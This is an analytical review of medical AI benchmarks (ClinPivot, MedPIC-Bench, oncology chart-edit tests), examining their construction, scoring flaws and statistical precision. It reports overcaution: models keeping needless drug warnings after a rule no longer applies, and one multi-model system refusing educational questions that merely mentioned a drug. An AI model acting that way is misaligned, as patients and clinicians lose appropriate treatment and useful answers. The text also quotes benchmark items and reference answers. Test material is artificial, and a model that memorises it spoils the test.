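| Moxifloxacin | Closely related to levofloxacin | Wrong | Unsafe for the same reason as levofloxacin |

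To find related drugs such as moxifloxacin, the program uses a standard classification of medicines, and falls back on their written descriptions if necessary.

ClinPivot has five families of constraint.

| Family | What the program adds | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindication | A history of a disease in which the original drug is contraindicated | 3,379 | 17% |
| Comorbidity | A second illness in which the original drug is contraindicated | 3,327 | 17% |
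| Drug interaction | A current medicine that interacts with the original drug | 5,201 | 26% |
| Allergy | An invented allergy to the original drug or its class | 5,653 | 28% |
| Off-label trade-off | A tempting drug that has support only in a related disease | 2,440 | 12% |

The off-label cases don't rule out any drug, so the indicated drug remains the right answer and the model should not switch to the tempting alternative. These cases help identify models that change their answer whenever a case contains something new.

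The contraindication and comorbidity families are nearly the same test, because both take a disease from the same kind of link and add it to the patient. They differ mainly in wording, and the phrase "a history of" can weaken the constraint, since the patient may have recovered. ClinPivot's five families therefore cover closer to four kinds of constraint.

An allergy case may test very little medical knowledge. If the description mentions an allergy to levofloxacin and levofloxacin is one of the options, a model can reject it by matching the words. An allergy to fluoroquinolones is harder, because rejecting levofloxacin then requires the knowledge that it is a fluoroquinolone. Automatic checking also requires the wording of each constraint to make clear which drug is ruled out. ClinPivot therefore seems to have no cases like the creatinine example, in which a reader has to calculate kidney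 function to find the constraint.

### Screening and splitting the cases

Cho and colleagues screened the finished cases with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model judged each case several times, with access to the reference answer and the supporting links. The researchers kept a case if the model judged it sound most of the time. They kept 87% of the cases, rejected 9% and discarded another 4% because the judgments were evenly split. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave similar overall results.

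The screen could remove cases but not correct their answers. It probably removed some nonsensical cases, such as those whose constraint had no bearing on the drug. But a model that is shown the proposed answer and the evidence for it may be biased toward approving it, and two models can make the same mistake about a drug. A case like the pneumonia example could also pass, because doxycycline is a sound answer even though amoxicillin is too.

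The researchers then divided the cases by disease, with 17,985 cases on 472 diseases for training and 2,015 cases on 55 other diseases for testing. A model trained on ClinPivot therefore can't simply memorise the treatments for the test diseases. The same drug can still appear in both sets. For example, a link between levofloxacin and myasthenia gravis could produce a training case about pneumonia and a test case about a kidney infection.

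A trained model might also learn which drugs tend to be correct, regardless of the patient. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from another test built on PrimeKG. GraphCare, a trained system adapted for the test, had to pick one drug out of five. It chose correctly in 61% of cases with the patient's data and 65% without it. When general facts about the drugs pointed to the wrong answer, it was correct in only 38% of cases.

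### What the large models scored

Cho and colleagues tested six large models on ClinPivot and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models scored 93 to 96% on MedQA and 62 to 69% on ClinPivot. They also ranked differently on the two tests. The comparison also included PubMedQA, in which a model reads the abstract of a medical study and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe. The researchers concluded that strong results on medical questions do not reliably predict good treatment decisions, and that leading models often fail to change a decision correctly.

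The first conclusion is well supported in a limited sense. A model that scores 95% on MedQA can't be expected to score anywhere near 95% on ClinPivot. The second is harder to establish, because a low score can have causes unrelated to constraints. ClinPivot offers up to six options, its descriptions are assembled from database text, and no panel of doctors set its answers.

A small model's score adds to the doubt. Qwen-3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, scored 62.48% on ClinPivot without extra training, about the same as the weakest of the six large models. If both results come from the same test cases, large models may be no better than small ones at acting on a constraint, or many of the reference answers may be arbitrary, in which case even a much better doctor or model could not score much higher. To find out which, the researchers would need to give physicians a sample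 of the cases without the reference answers, and see how often the physicians agreed with those answers and with each other.

The researchers also limited each answer to 256 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 190 English words, which left little room for reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, models such as GPT-5.5 generate internal reasoning before they respond. If a service counts that reasoning toward the limit, the model can run out of tokens before it answers. ClinPivot's scoring program first looks for the letter or number of an option, and if it finds none, it looks for the name of the reference drug. The program could therefore mark an unfinished answer correct because it mentioned the reference drug, or incorrect because it stopped before naming it.

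This limit probably doesn't explain most of the gap. If it also applied to MedQA, the models still scored at least 93% there. But choosing a drug for a patient with a constraint may take more steps than answering a typical exam question, and a rerun with a higher limit would show whether raising it helps.

### Whether a wrong answer means that the model failed to switch

Cho and colleagues did not score any base cases. For example, they gave each model the case of the man with pneumonia and myasthenia gravis, but not the same case without myasthenia gravis. Retention and pair accuracy can't be calculated from their results because both measures require answers to the base cases.

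The way the program chooses the original drug makes this more serious. It samples a₀ from all the drugs that the graph lists for the disease, so a₀ need not be the usual treatment or the one the model would normally choose. Suppose a model would give amoxicillin to almost anyone with mild pneumonia. In the example, it picks amoxicillin and gets no mark, although it did not persist with levofloxacin and would not have prescribed it anyway. Another model that would give everyone doxycycline gets the mark, even though it would have made the same choice without the words "myasthenia gravis". Over thousands of cases, the score mixes the use of constraints with agreement about which drug to prefer.

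Anyone with the data could easily reduce this problem by deleting the constraint from each description and running the models again. Accuracy on the shortened cases would mean little, because many would have several correct answers. But comparing the two runs would show how often adding the constraint changed a model's choice, and in which cases the model chose a₀ without it. Retention calculated on only those cases would be a much better measure of whether models keep choosing a drug after it becomes unsafe.

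A model could switch to a good drug and still be marked wrong. The guideline by Metlay and colleagues lists both amoxicillin and doxycycline for outpatients with pneumonia who don't have conditions such as diabetes or chronic heart disease. ClinPivot accepts only one of them, and the program may use the other as a wrong option. Cho and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they describe the reference answer as a choice derived from the graph under the constructed constraints, and warn that it is not a recommendation ranked by clinical guidelines.

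How much this lowers the scores depends on how many cases have a second good option. If half of them did, a perfect prescriber who picked between the two good drugs at random would score 75%. About 62% of the cases would need a second good option for that score to fall to 69%, the top score among the six models. That share seems high after the screen, but the screen was not designed to find such cases.

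### What a link in the graph can establish

Each link in PrimeKG records the type of relation between two items, but not severity, dose or the level of kidney function at which a problem begins. When a patient with weak kidneys takes levofloxacin, the right response is to lengthen the interval between doses, but the graph can only record a contraindication or omit it.

Drug interactions show the difficulty best. PrimeKG has about 1.3 million pairs of interacting drugs, an average of 336 partners per drug. Doctors could hardly prescribe anything to a patient on several medicines if every pair were forbidden. Many interactions, such as that between warfarin and levofloxacin, call only for closer monitoring. Cho and colleagues treat the interaction family as optional and say they include it only when the source supports reading the interaction as a real clinical constraint. The family still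 makes up about a quarter of ClinPivot, so the scores depend a good deal on how well that filter worked.

Contraindication links have a similar weakness. Du and colleagues searched 28,582 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, a large American collection of hospital records, for patients whose blood tests showed an organ problem, such as a creatinine above 2.0, that was missing from the coded diagnoses. In 29.9% of the stays, such a patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for the problem. Some of those prescriptions may have been mistakes, but nearly a third of stays seems too many for all of them to be. Intensive-care doctors often accept a relative contraindication because the alternatives are worse, and a model that prescribes such a drug in ClinPivot may be making the same judgment.

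Du and colleagues also found that a model given links from PrimeKG follows them whether or not real prescribing patterns support them. They conclude that tracing an answer to a link does not show that the answer is clinically correct. The same is true of ClinPivot's reference answers, which come with supporting links that let a reader trace each answer only as far as the database.

Models may also get cases wrong because they don't know what the graph contains. In a smaller test, Du and colleagues used volunteers from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They paired people so that a drug was contraindicated for one and not the other, so a model could not succeed by judging the drug alone. Qwen3.5-9B got 57% of 70 questions right when it saw the person's record, which is not clearly better than guessing. It got 79% when it also saw PrimeKG's list of contraindications for the drug,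 so most of its improvement came from being told which facts the test counted as true.

The models in ClinPivot didn't see the graph either. A wrong answer could mean that a model had learned about the contraindication but didn't apply it, that it had never learned about it, or that there was good reason to disagree with the graph. Only the first is a failure to act on known facts. Asking each model separately whether the drug is safe with the added condition would help to distinguish the three.

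The data may also be out of date. Chandak and colleagues downloaded their main drug databases at the end of May and the beginning of June 2021. They later checked 11 drugs that had gained new approvals over the following year and found that PrimeKG already linked only one of them to its new disease. The link between tirzepatide and type 2 diabetes was missing. If ClinPivot's graph has not been updated since, a model could lose a mark for choosing tirzepatide, which was approved in 2022, for a diabetic patient. Chandak and colleagues published instructions for rebuilding the graph from newer data, so future versions of the test could avoid this problem.

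### How precise the scores are

Cho and colleagues give no error bars for the six large models. If the 2,015 test cases were unrelated, a score of 65% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way. The actual margin is probably wider, because the cases come from only 55 diseases, with about 37 linked cases for each.

The extra uncertainty depends on r, the correlation between results for the same disease. The ClinPivot paper does not report r, but other tests give a rough idea of its size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* includes two reading comprehension tests, DROP and RACE-H, and MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages. Allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. Given each test's group sizes, those ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The table applies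 these correlations to ClinPivot, using the formula 1 + (k − 1) × r with k = 36.6.

| Correlation within a disease | Equivalent number of unrelated cases | 95% margin for a score of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,015 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.1 | 442 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.3 | 172 | ±7.1 points |
| 0.5 | 107 | ±9.0 points |

ClinPivot is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, because cases on the same disease can have different original drugs and constraints. But the formula assumes that every disease has the same number of cases, and the margins are wider if most cases come from a few diseases.

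Fifty-five diseases is also close to the minimum for this kind of correction. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual threshold. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard confidence intervals can fail on small tests even after the correction and favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

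None of this threatens the gap between MedQA and ClinPivot. It is at least 24 points, far more than any margin in the table. The order of the models is another matter. When two models answer the same cases, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. If ρ is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the result is the same as the standard error of one model, so the margins in the table also apply roughly to differences. The best and worst of the six models are 7 points apart on ClinPivot. That is a clear difference if r is 0 or 0.1, but not if it is 0.3. Six scores spread over 7 points are on average 1.4 points apart, so the test can't reliably separate a typical model from the next one in any row.

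MedQA has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its standard English test set has 1,273 questions, so the margin of error is slightly more than 1 point for scores near 95%, while the six models are about 0.6 points apart on average. Some models would probably change places if either test used new questions of the same kind. The differences in rank between the two tests are therefore weak evidence that the tests measure different abilities.

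Cho and colleagues do report standard errors for the experiments in which they trained versions of Qwen. They calculated these errors from five runs with different random seeds, but the runs add no new diseases.

### An avoidance figure that does not fit

The ClinPivot paper reports a "pivot sensitivity" of 41.35% and an accuracy of 62.48% for the untrained Qwen-3-8B. Pivot sensitivity is a narrow version of the avoidance rate that treats only the original drug as banned, so a switch from levofloxacin to moxifloxacin would count as a success.

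Taken at face value, the figure means Qwen chose the banned drug in 58.65% of the cases where it was banned. A model picking at random from six options would choose it in about 17%. If the two percentages were compatible, this would be strong evidence that the model sticks to the original drug.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the highest possible accuracy gives the largest share m of cases that could ban the original drug:

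(1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − avoidance rate) = 37.52 ÷ 58.65, or about 64%

In the whole release, the four families that rule out the original drug make up 88% of the cases. With that mix, a model with an avoidance rate of 41.35% could answer at most 48.5% correctly, which is 14 points below the reported accuracy. Neither chance nor averaging over five runs can explain the gap, since the limit holds for each run and therefore for the average.

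The test set might have a much higher proportion of off-label cases than the release as a whole. It would need at least 726 to bring the share of bans down to 64%. That is 30% of all the off-label cases in ClinPivot, while the test set has only 10% of all cases. Whole diseases go into one set or the other, so the mix could be uneven, but this would be a large imbalance.

Another possibility is that many cases rule out the original drug without offering it as an answer option. The program includes the drug when it would make a useful wrong answer, so it may omit it from some cases. The figures could be consistent if Cho and colleagues left such cases out of the calculation and the original drug was missing from at least 27% of the cases in the four families.

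Both estimates are generous because they assume that Qwen was right in every case where it did not choose the banned drug. If it got 80% of those cases right, only about 37% of the test cases could ban the original drug. The test set would then need more than 1,260 off-label cases, over half of those in the release, or the original drug would have to be missing from most of the cases that ban it. The researchers may also have calculated the figure differently from how they describe, or one of the two numbers may be a mistake.

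Until somebody resolves this, the 41.35% is poor evidence of how often Qwen keeps a banned drug. The accuracy may still be correct, since it doesn't depend on how the researchers defined a ban. Each case's metadata lists its constraint type, options and banned drugs, so a count over the 2,015 test cases would show whether either explanation works.

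## Paired cases in which a safety warning starts or stops applying

ClinPivot has no base cases, so its scores can't show whether a model's choice depended on the constraint. MedPIC-Bench, the August 2026 test by Hou and colleagues, can show this because it uses paired cases. Both cases in a pair contain the same question about the same drugs, but in most pairs one fact about the patient makes a safety rule apply in one case (activation) and not in the other (deactivation).

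### From a published rule to a pair of questions

The rules come from four sources: the Beers Criteria, which list drugs that are often a poor choice for people aged 65 and over; the FDA's rule on how drug labels must describe risks in pregnancy and breastfeeding; an Australian government database on medicines in pregnancy; and the KIDs List, which covers drugs that may be unsuitable for children. The physician Mark Beers and colleagues drew up the first version of the Beers Criteria in 1991 for nursing homes, and the American Geriatrics Society now maintains them.

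Many Beers entries include conditions, so they suit such a test. *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023) advises against most antipsychotics for people with Parkinson's disease but exempts quetiapine and two others. It also advises against antiepileptic drugs for older people with a history of falls, except to treat seizures or mood disorders. An older woman who has fallen should therefore usually avoid an antiepileptic for nerve pain, but the warning no longer applies if she has epilepsy.

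Hou and colleagues turned each recommendation into a record with five fields: the drug, the population, the relevant fact about the patient, the recommended action and any exceptions. A language model drafted the entries, and the researchers checked every field against the source and finalized it by hand. A script then wrote the questions. It took wrong options from the same source tables or from common drugs that don't trigger the rule in that case, and added "None of the above" where appropriate. To make a linked case, it changed the relevant fact and kept the other details the same where possible.

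Experts reviewed every question, a stricter check than ClinPivot's screening by another model. They checked the patient's details, the wrong options, the contrast within each pair, and whether the source supported the answer. The researchers dropped any question that failed a check or remained in dispute after discussion. Reviewers initially agreed 85.3% of the time on whether a question was valid. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 92% of questions would agree about as often, so this figure is weak evidence of how reliable their judgments were.

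The final test has 467 questions: 284 fixed questions, which show one version of a patient, and 183 counterfactual questions, which have a controlled change and form 89 linked pairs. The published percentages are consistent with 71 activation questions and 68 deactivation questions. In the other 44 counterfactual questions, the right answer presumably changes from one drug or set of drugs to another.

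### A painkiller that needs no dose change

One deactivation question is based on a rule that recommends a lower dose of ordinary (immediate-release) tramadol, an opioid painkiller, for older adults whose *creatinine clearance* is below 30 mL a minute. Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, and it is estimated with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. When clearance falls, the body excretes tramadol and its main breakdown product more slowly, according to *Tramadol Extended-Release for the Management of Pain due to Osteoarthritis*. Both can therefore build up between doses.

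The patient is a 73-year-old man with chronic back pain that other painkillers don't control well. His creatinine clearance is 52. The question asks which drug needs a lower dose because of his kidneys, and the options are acetaminophen, codeine, hydrocodone, tramadol and "None of the above". Tramadol needs a lower dose when clearance is below 30, so the reference answer is "None of the above". If his clearance were 25, the answer would be tramadol.

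Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the clearance of 52 and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then added that patients with moderate kidney impairment should take less tramadol, and gave tramadol as its final answer.

Lingshu's mistake resembles a sensible rule of thumb. *The First 24 Hours of Hospital Admission*, a study of older patients with chronic kidney disease, found that most of the drugs needing a dose adjustment were for patients with a clearance of 30 to 60. AAPM&R's *Polypharmacy Table 4* (2017), from an American society of rehabilitation doctors, gives a threshold of 60 for the nerve-pain drugs gabapentin and pregabalin, but 30 for tramadol. A model that had learned the general pattern but not each drug's threshold would answer as Lingshu did.

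The reference answer also conflicts with advice cited in a review, *New Technique for Tramadol Dose Accuracy*, to start any opioid at a lower dose than usual when estimated kidney function is between 30 and 89. By that advice, the man needs a lower starting dose of codeine, hydrocodone or tramadol, so the reference answer and Lingshu's answer are both wrong. The question doesn't specify which rule to follow, so an answer marked wrong may simply reflect a different source, as it may in ClinPivot.

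### What the 28 models scored

Hou and colleagues gave the questions to 12 medical models, 9 general models with public weights and 7 commercial models. They presented linked cases separately, so a model could not compare them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Fixed | Counterfactual | Activation | Deactivation | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
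| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Mean of all 28 | 63.6 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

Every model did worse on the counterfactual questions than on the fixed ones, by an average of 18.5 points (95% range 12.6 to 24.0, from a cluster bootstrap). The size of the drop depends on the mix of questions. On activation questions, the models averaged only 6 points lower than on the fixed questions. Most of the drop comes from the deactivation questions and the 44 other counterfactual questions. Accuracy on those 44, inferred from the averages, was about 37%, the same as on the deactivation questions.

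Of the 28 models, 25 did better on activation cases, where a warning starts to apply, than on deactivation cases, where it stops applying. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and two small medical models that did poorly on both, HealthGPT-Pro-4B and Hulu-Med-7B. In the 67 pairs that match the two kinds of case, models were more than twice as likely to get only the activation case right as only the deactivation case. This was true of medical, general and commercial models. Models show a similar asymmetry when they revise risk estimates after learning new facts.

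The asymmetry varies between model versions. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the activation score rose by 11 percentage points, while the deactivation score rose by 50, from 19 to 53 of the 68 questions. After examining the pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, Hou and colleagues suggest that it checks each judgment against the conditions of the rule, but it got both members right in fewer than half the pairs. The newer GPT-5.2, however, scored below GPT-5 in every column.

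Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3, so comparing the two models gives a rough test of the effect of medical training. MedGemma 27B scored 22.6 points higher than Gemma 3 27B on activation and 22.1 points higher on deactivation. The gap between activation and deactivation was about 43 points in Gemma and 44 in MedGemma. Medical training seems to have helped with both kinds of question without making the model less inclined to warn.

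Scores also varied with the fact that changed:

| Fact about the patient | Mean accuracy on counterfactual questions |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 84.5% |
| Kidney function or dose threshold | 51.5% |
| Age threshold | 46.8% |
| Drug interaction | 39.1% |
| Several clinical facts combined | 37.7% |
| Presence of another condition | 30.0% |

Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. Models do well when a plainly stated fact, such as pregnancy, points directly to a well-known danger, but worse when a fact should narrow or cancel a broad warning. The categories may also contain different shares of activation and deactivation questions, which would affect how they rank. Neurology and cardiology were the hardest departments, where commercial models averaged 40.7% and 42.9%, compared with 96.4% in obstetrics and gynecology.

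### What the models wrote in their explanations

Each model gave a short explanation before its answer. Among the wrong answers to deactivation questions, 85.6% mentioned the fact that had changed and 69.8% kept the same drug selection, so at least 55% did both. Hou and colleagues conclude that models often recognize the new fact but don't base the answer on it.

The figures rule out the explanation that the models mostly overlooked the fact, but they are weaker evidence about what went wrong afterwards. A model that wrongly believes tramadol needs a lower dose when clearance is below 60 will mention the clearance of 52 and recommend a lower dose. Asking each model separately for the tramadol threshold would identify such cases. The Lingshu answer is a clearer failure because the model reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it, but it is only one example. Other experiments also find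 that a model's stated reasons don't always determine its answer.

A third possibility, which has little to do with medicine, is that the model tends to avoid the answer "None of the above" and so names a drug even when it has determined that none needs a warning.

### The trouble with "None of the above"

In a deactivation case, the right answer often changes from a drug to "None of the above". Language models choose this option too rarely even when no warning is involved. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions:

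| Model | Original | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns rather than reason about the case. A tendency to avoid the option would also lower scores, so their experiment has the same ambiguity as the deactivation questions.

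*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on general exam questions. Scores stayed close to the originals when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, but fell by 30 to 50% when it replaced the right one. The option would therefore lower scores on deactivation questions but hardly affect activation questions, where it is a wrong answer.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much of the asymmetry this could explain. Let w be the share of deactivation cases in which a model correctly concludes that no listed drug needs a warning, and q the share of those in which it then picks "None of the above". If that is always the right answer,

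deactivation accuracy = w × q

The six models that Bedi and colleagues tested gave 364 correct answers to the original questions and 255 to the changed ones, so q might be about 70%. Average deactivation accuracy was 37.1%, which is 21 points below the average for activation. Dividing it by a q of 70% gives a w of about 53%, which is only 5 points below. If q is 90%, w is 41% and most of the asymmetry remains.

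For newer models, the higher value of q is often more plausible. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) repeated the replacement with 300 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong option in 16% of them, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8%. But the prompt told the models that the right answer might be missing, and on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, the rates were 25 to 41%. Hou and colleagues also tested many small and older models, for which a lower q is likely.

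Some models do badly on both kinds of test. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that when "None of the above" was correct, all four Gemma 3 models they tested chose it less often than random guessing would. The two Gemma 3 models in MedPIC-Bench scored 7.4% and 10.3% on deactivation, among the lowest results. GPT-5.2 chose the option in about half of the difficult cases that Guo and colleagues took from a medical journal. This overlap would be expected if avoiding the option lowered deactivation scores, but a generally weak model would also do badly on both.

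Other results suggest that the "None of the above" option isn't the whole explanation. The 44 remaining counterfactual questions were as hard as the deactivation ones, even though many of their answers are probably drugs. Some may require several drugs, though, which the exact-match rule makes harder. Models also scored 84.5% overall on the pregnancy questions. If those were split evenly between activation and deactivation, models must have answered at least 69% of the deactivation half correctly, so they would have been choosing "None of the above" fairly reliably when the change in the patient was obvious.

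Gemini 3.1 Pro withdraws a warning that no longer applies in most cases, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that models cannot do this. Many of the other models probably apply warnings too broadly, but the size of the problem is uncertain because Hou and colleagues don't separate it from the effect of the answer format.

### How to separate the two explanations

A better test would vary the warning and the answer format independently. The table shows how this could work for the man with a clearance of 52, using AAPM&R's thresholds for tramadol and gabapentin.

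| Version of the question | Right answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original options, including tramadol | None of the above | Either explanation |
| Gabapentin replaces codeine and hydrocodone | Gabapentin alone | If the model adds tramadol, its warning is too broad |
| Only drugs with no kidney warning | None of the above | The model is reluctant to use the option |
| "Does this patient need a lower dose of tramadol?" | No | The warning is too broad |

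In the second version, the model has to withdraw the tramadol warning but can still name a drug. It must be allowed to select more than one, because if it picked only gabapentin, the answer might not show how it assessed tramadol. The third version requires "None of the above" but has no tempting warning to withdraw. If a model failed only the first and third versions, the format would be the likely cause. If it failed the first, second and fourth, it probably either used the wrong threshold or failed to apply the right one. The separate question about the threshold could show which.

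"None of the above" should also appear in versions where it is wrong, because some models overuse it. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports this overuse in models that read images and text. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of scientific knowledge, includes a way to decline in both versions of each question. Only one version contains the right answer, so the researchers can count needless refusals and wrong guesses separately.

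A model might also pick a wrong option because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Kim and Jung (2026) addressed this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* by counting only maths questions that a model had answered correctly in three runs. They then removed the right option and told the model to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19%. A similar filter for MedPIC-Bench would keep only rules whose thresholds the model could state correctly when asked directly.

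When Kim and Jung mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31% of the questions it had previously solved. When they also told it to abstain if no option was valid, the figure fell to 9%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 24% to 13%. The easiest check would be to rerun MedPIC-Bench with a similar instruction to abstain. If deactivation scores rose sharply and activation scores stayed the same, much of the published asymmetry would be due to the format.

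Training a model to choose "None of the above" can make it less accurate when that option is wrong. After Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples with "None of the above", its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when the option was correct but fell from 64% to 55% when it was wrong. If such training made a model better at recognizing when a warning no longer applies, evaluators would also need to check that it hadn't started to miss real warnings.

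### What needless warnings cost patients

Many questions in MedPIC-Bench ask which drug to avoid, use cautiously or give at a lower dose, although some of the fixed questions ask for a treatment. The correct answer for the man with back pain, "None of the above", doesn't show whether a model would prescribe him tramadol, or at what dose. A model may also correctly identify a risky drug without knowing what to give instead. Doctors have the same problem, and the American Geriatrics Society's *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025) announced a companion guide to help them find safer treatments.

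If his doctor followed Lingshu's answer, the man would get less tramadol than he could safely take under the rule, and his pain might continue. The doctor might also switch him to another opioid that is no safer for him. In other cases, a needless warning could lead a doctor to withhold the best available drug. The panel behind the Beers Criteria calls the criteria "a blunt instrument" and says that "avoid" does not mean an absolute contraindication unless the drug's label lists one. It also asks that nobody use the criteria punitively, because some patients have good reasons to take a listed drug.

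Needless warnings can outnumber useful ones when few patients meet the condition for a rule. On average, the models got 62.9% of deactivation questions wrong and kept the same drug selection in 69.8% of those errors, or about 44% of all deactivation cases. If a rule applied to 10 patients in 100 and the models did as well as in the test, they would give about 6 correct warnings and 40 needless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would give about 7 correct warnings and at most 20 needless ones. The models would probably give fewer needless warnings for real patients, since many are far from any threshold, but doctors who see mostly needless warnings may start to ignore the correct ones.

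Safety checks can also make a system less useful for other tasks. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system, made up of several models, that compares drugs with the patient's condition before it writes a document. When this check ran on every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points in a 50-case trial. The system had begun to refuse educational questions that merely mentioned a drug.

Missed warnings do serious harm too. *The First 24 Hours of Hospital Admission* found 192 unsuitable prescriptions among patients with impaired kidneys, 125 of them for drugs that the patient's kidney function ruled out. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites estimates that medication errors cause between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year in the UK.

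How cautious a model should be depends on the drug. If a rule applies to 10 patients in 100, warning everyone is better than warning no one only if a missed warning does more than nine times as much harm as a needless one. That is easily true for penicillin after anaphylaxis when another antibiotic would work, but much less clear for a slightly high dose of tramadol in a man whose pain is already poorly controlled.

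## Cancer cases with an altered chart or a resistance mutation

MedPIC-Bench questions are a few sentences long and name the drugs to judge, but a cancer patient's chart can fill dozens of pages, and one laboratory result in it can decide whether a drug will work. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models act on such facts. Turk edited patients' charts and compared a model's recommendations before and after each edit. Ashrafi and Daneshjou instead compared cases in which a mutation makes the tumour resist the proposed drug with similar cases in which the tumour should respond. The wrong drug in these tests is often ineffective rather than poisonous, but it still has side effects and delays treatment that might work.

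### Editing the chart

Turk's 224 cases, published in May 2026, come from tumour boards, where specialists meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Half of the charts are longer than about 80,000 characters, or roughly 13,000 English words.

Before he ran any model, Turk wrote a catalogue of 12 edits. Each entry specifies which charts qualify, which text a program should replace, insert or delete, how the recommendations should change, and how to score the result. Writing the catalogue first kept him from picking out the most striking edits afterwards. But he wrote the rules alone, and no oncologist had vetted them.

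The model under test summarises the original chart and recommends treatments, then does the same for the edited chart. A second model compares the change in recommendations with the expected change and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point on the scale described earlier. The average is the Causal Sensitivity Score. Six models scored between 0.309 and 0.473.

| Edit | Edited charts | Lowest score | Highest score |
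|---|---|---|---|
| Change a biomarker (a measured feature of the tumour) | 129 | 0.326 (GPT-5.4) | 0.523 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Add a treatment that has already failed | 269 | 0.582 (GPT-5.4) | 0.868 (Grok 4.20) |
| Delete the mentions of a biomarker | 80 | 0.225 (Grok 4.20) | 0.406 (GPT-5) |
| Add or remove past surgery | 306 | 0.039 (GPT-5.4) | 0.172 (Grok 4.20) |
| Change the stage of the disease | 5 | 0.300 (GPT-5.4) | 1.000 (GPT-5, Grok 4.20) |

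The edits that add a failed treatment are the closest to a constraint, since a drug is normally a poor choice if the tumour has already grown despite it. Excluding the changes of stage, which cover only five charts, models handled these edits best, perhaps because the new text names the failed treatment.

The surgery edits remove the record of an operation. Under the catalogue, the model should then stop describing its treatment as *adjuvant* (given after surgery to kill any remaining cancer cells) and present it as the main treatment. The drugs themselves might stay the same, so a low score here is weak evidence of whether a model would prescribe a banned drug. Surgery edits also make up 39% of the total, so they lower every model's overall score. Without them, the six models would score between 0.48 and 0.66.

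### A worked example: HER2

HER2 is a protein that some breast and stomach tumours carry in large amounts, and several drugs attach to it. Suppose a chart describes a woman with HER2-positive breast cancer that has spread, and a model recommends trastuzumab and pertuzumab with chemotherapy, the standard first treatment. The program then replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative". The model should drop every HER2 drug on Turk's list: trastuzumab, pertuzumab, tucatinib and trastuzumab deruxtecan (T-DXd), an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug into the tumour. The model gets 1 point if it drops all of them, 0.5 if it drops only some or only hedges in its explanation, and 0 if it changes nothing.

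Turk's rule is sound for trastuzumab and pertuzumab but more doubtful for T-DXd. Laboratories grade HER2 staining from 0 to 3+. According to the College of American Pathologists' *HER2-Low Breast Carcinoma*, tumours with weak staining count as HER2-negative under the usual criteria, yet patients with advanced disease are candidates for T-DXd. FDA (2025) extended the approval to some tumours with even fainter staining, after a trial in which patients on T-DXd went a median of 13.2 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 8.1 months on chemotherapy. The rule would give half a point to a model that dropped trastuzumab and pertuzumab but suggested T-DXd, even though that answer could be right for many "HER2-negative" patients.

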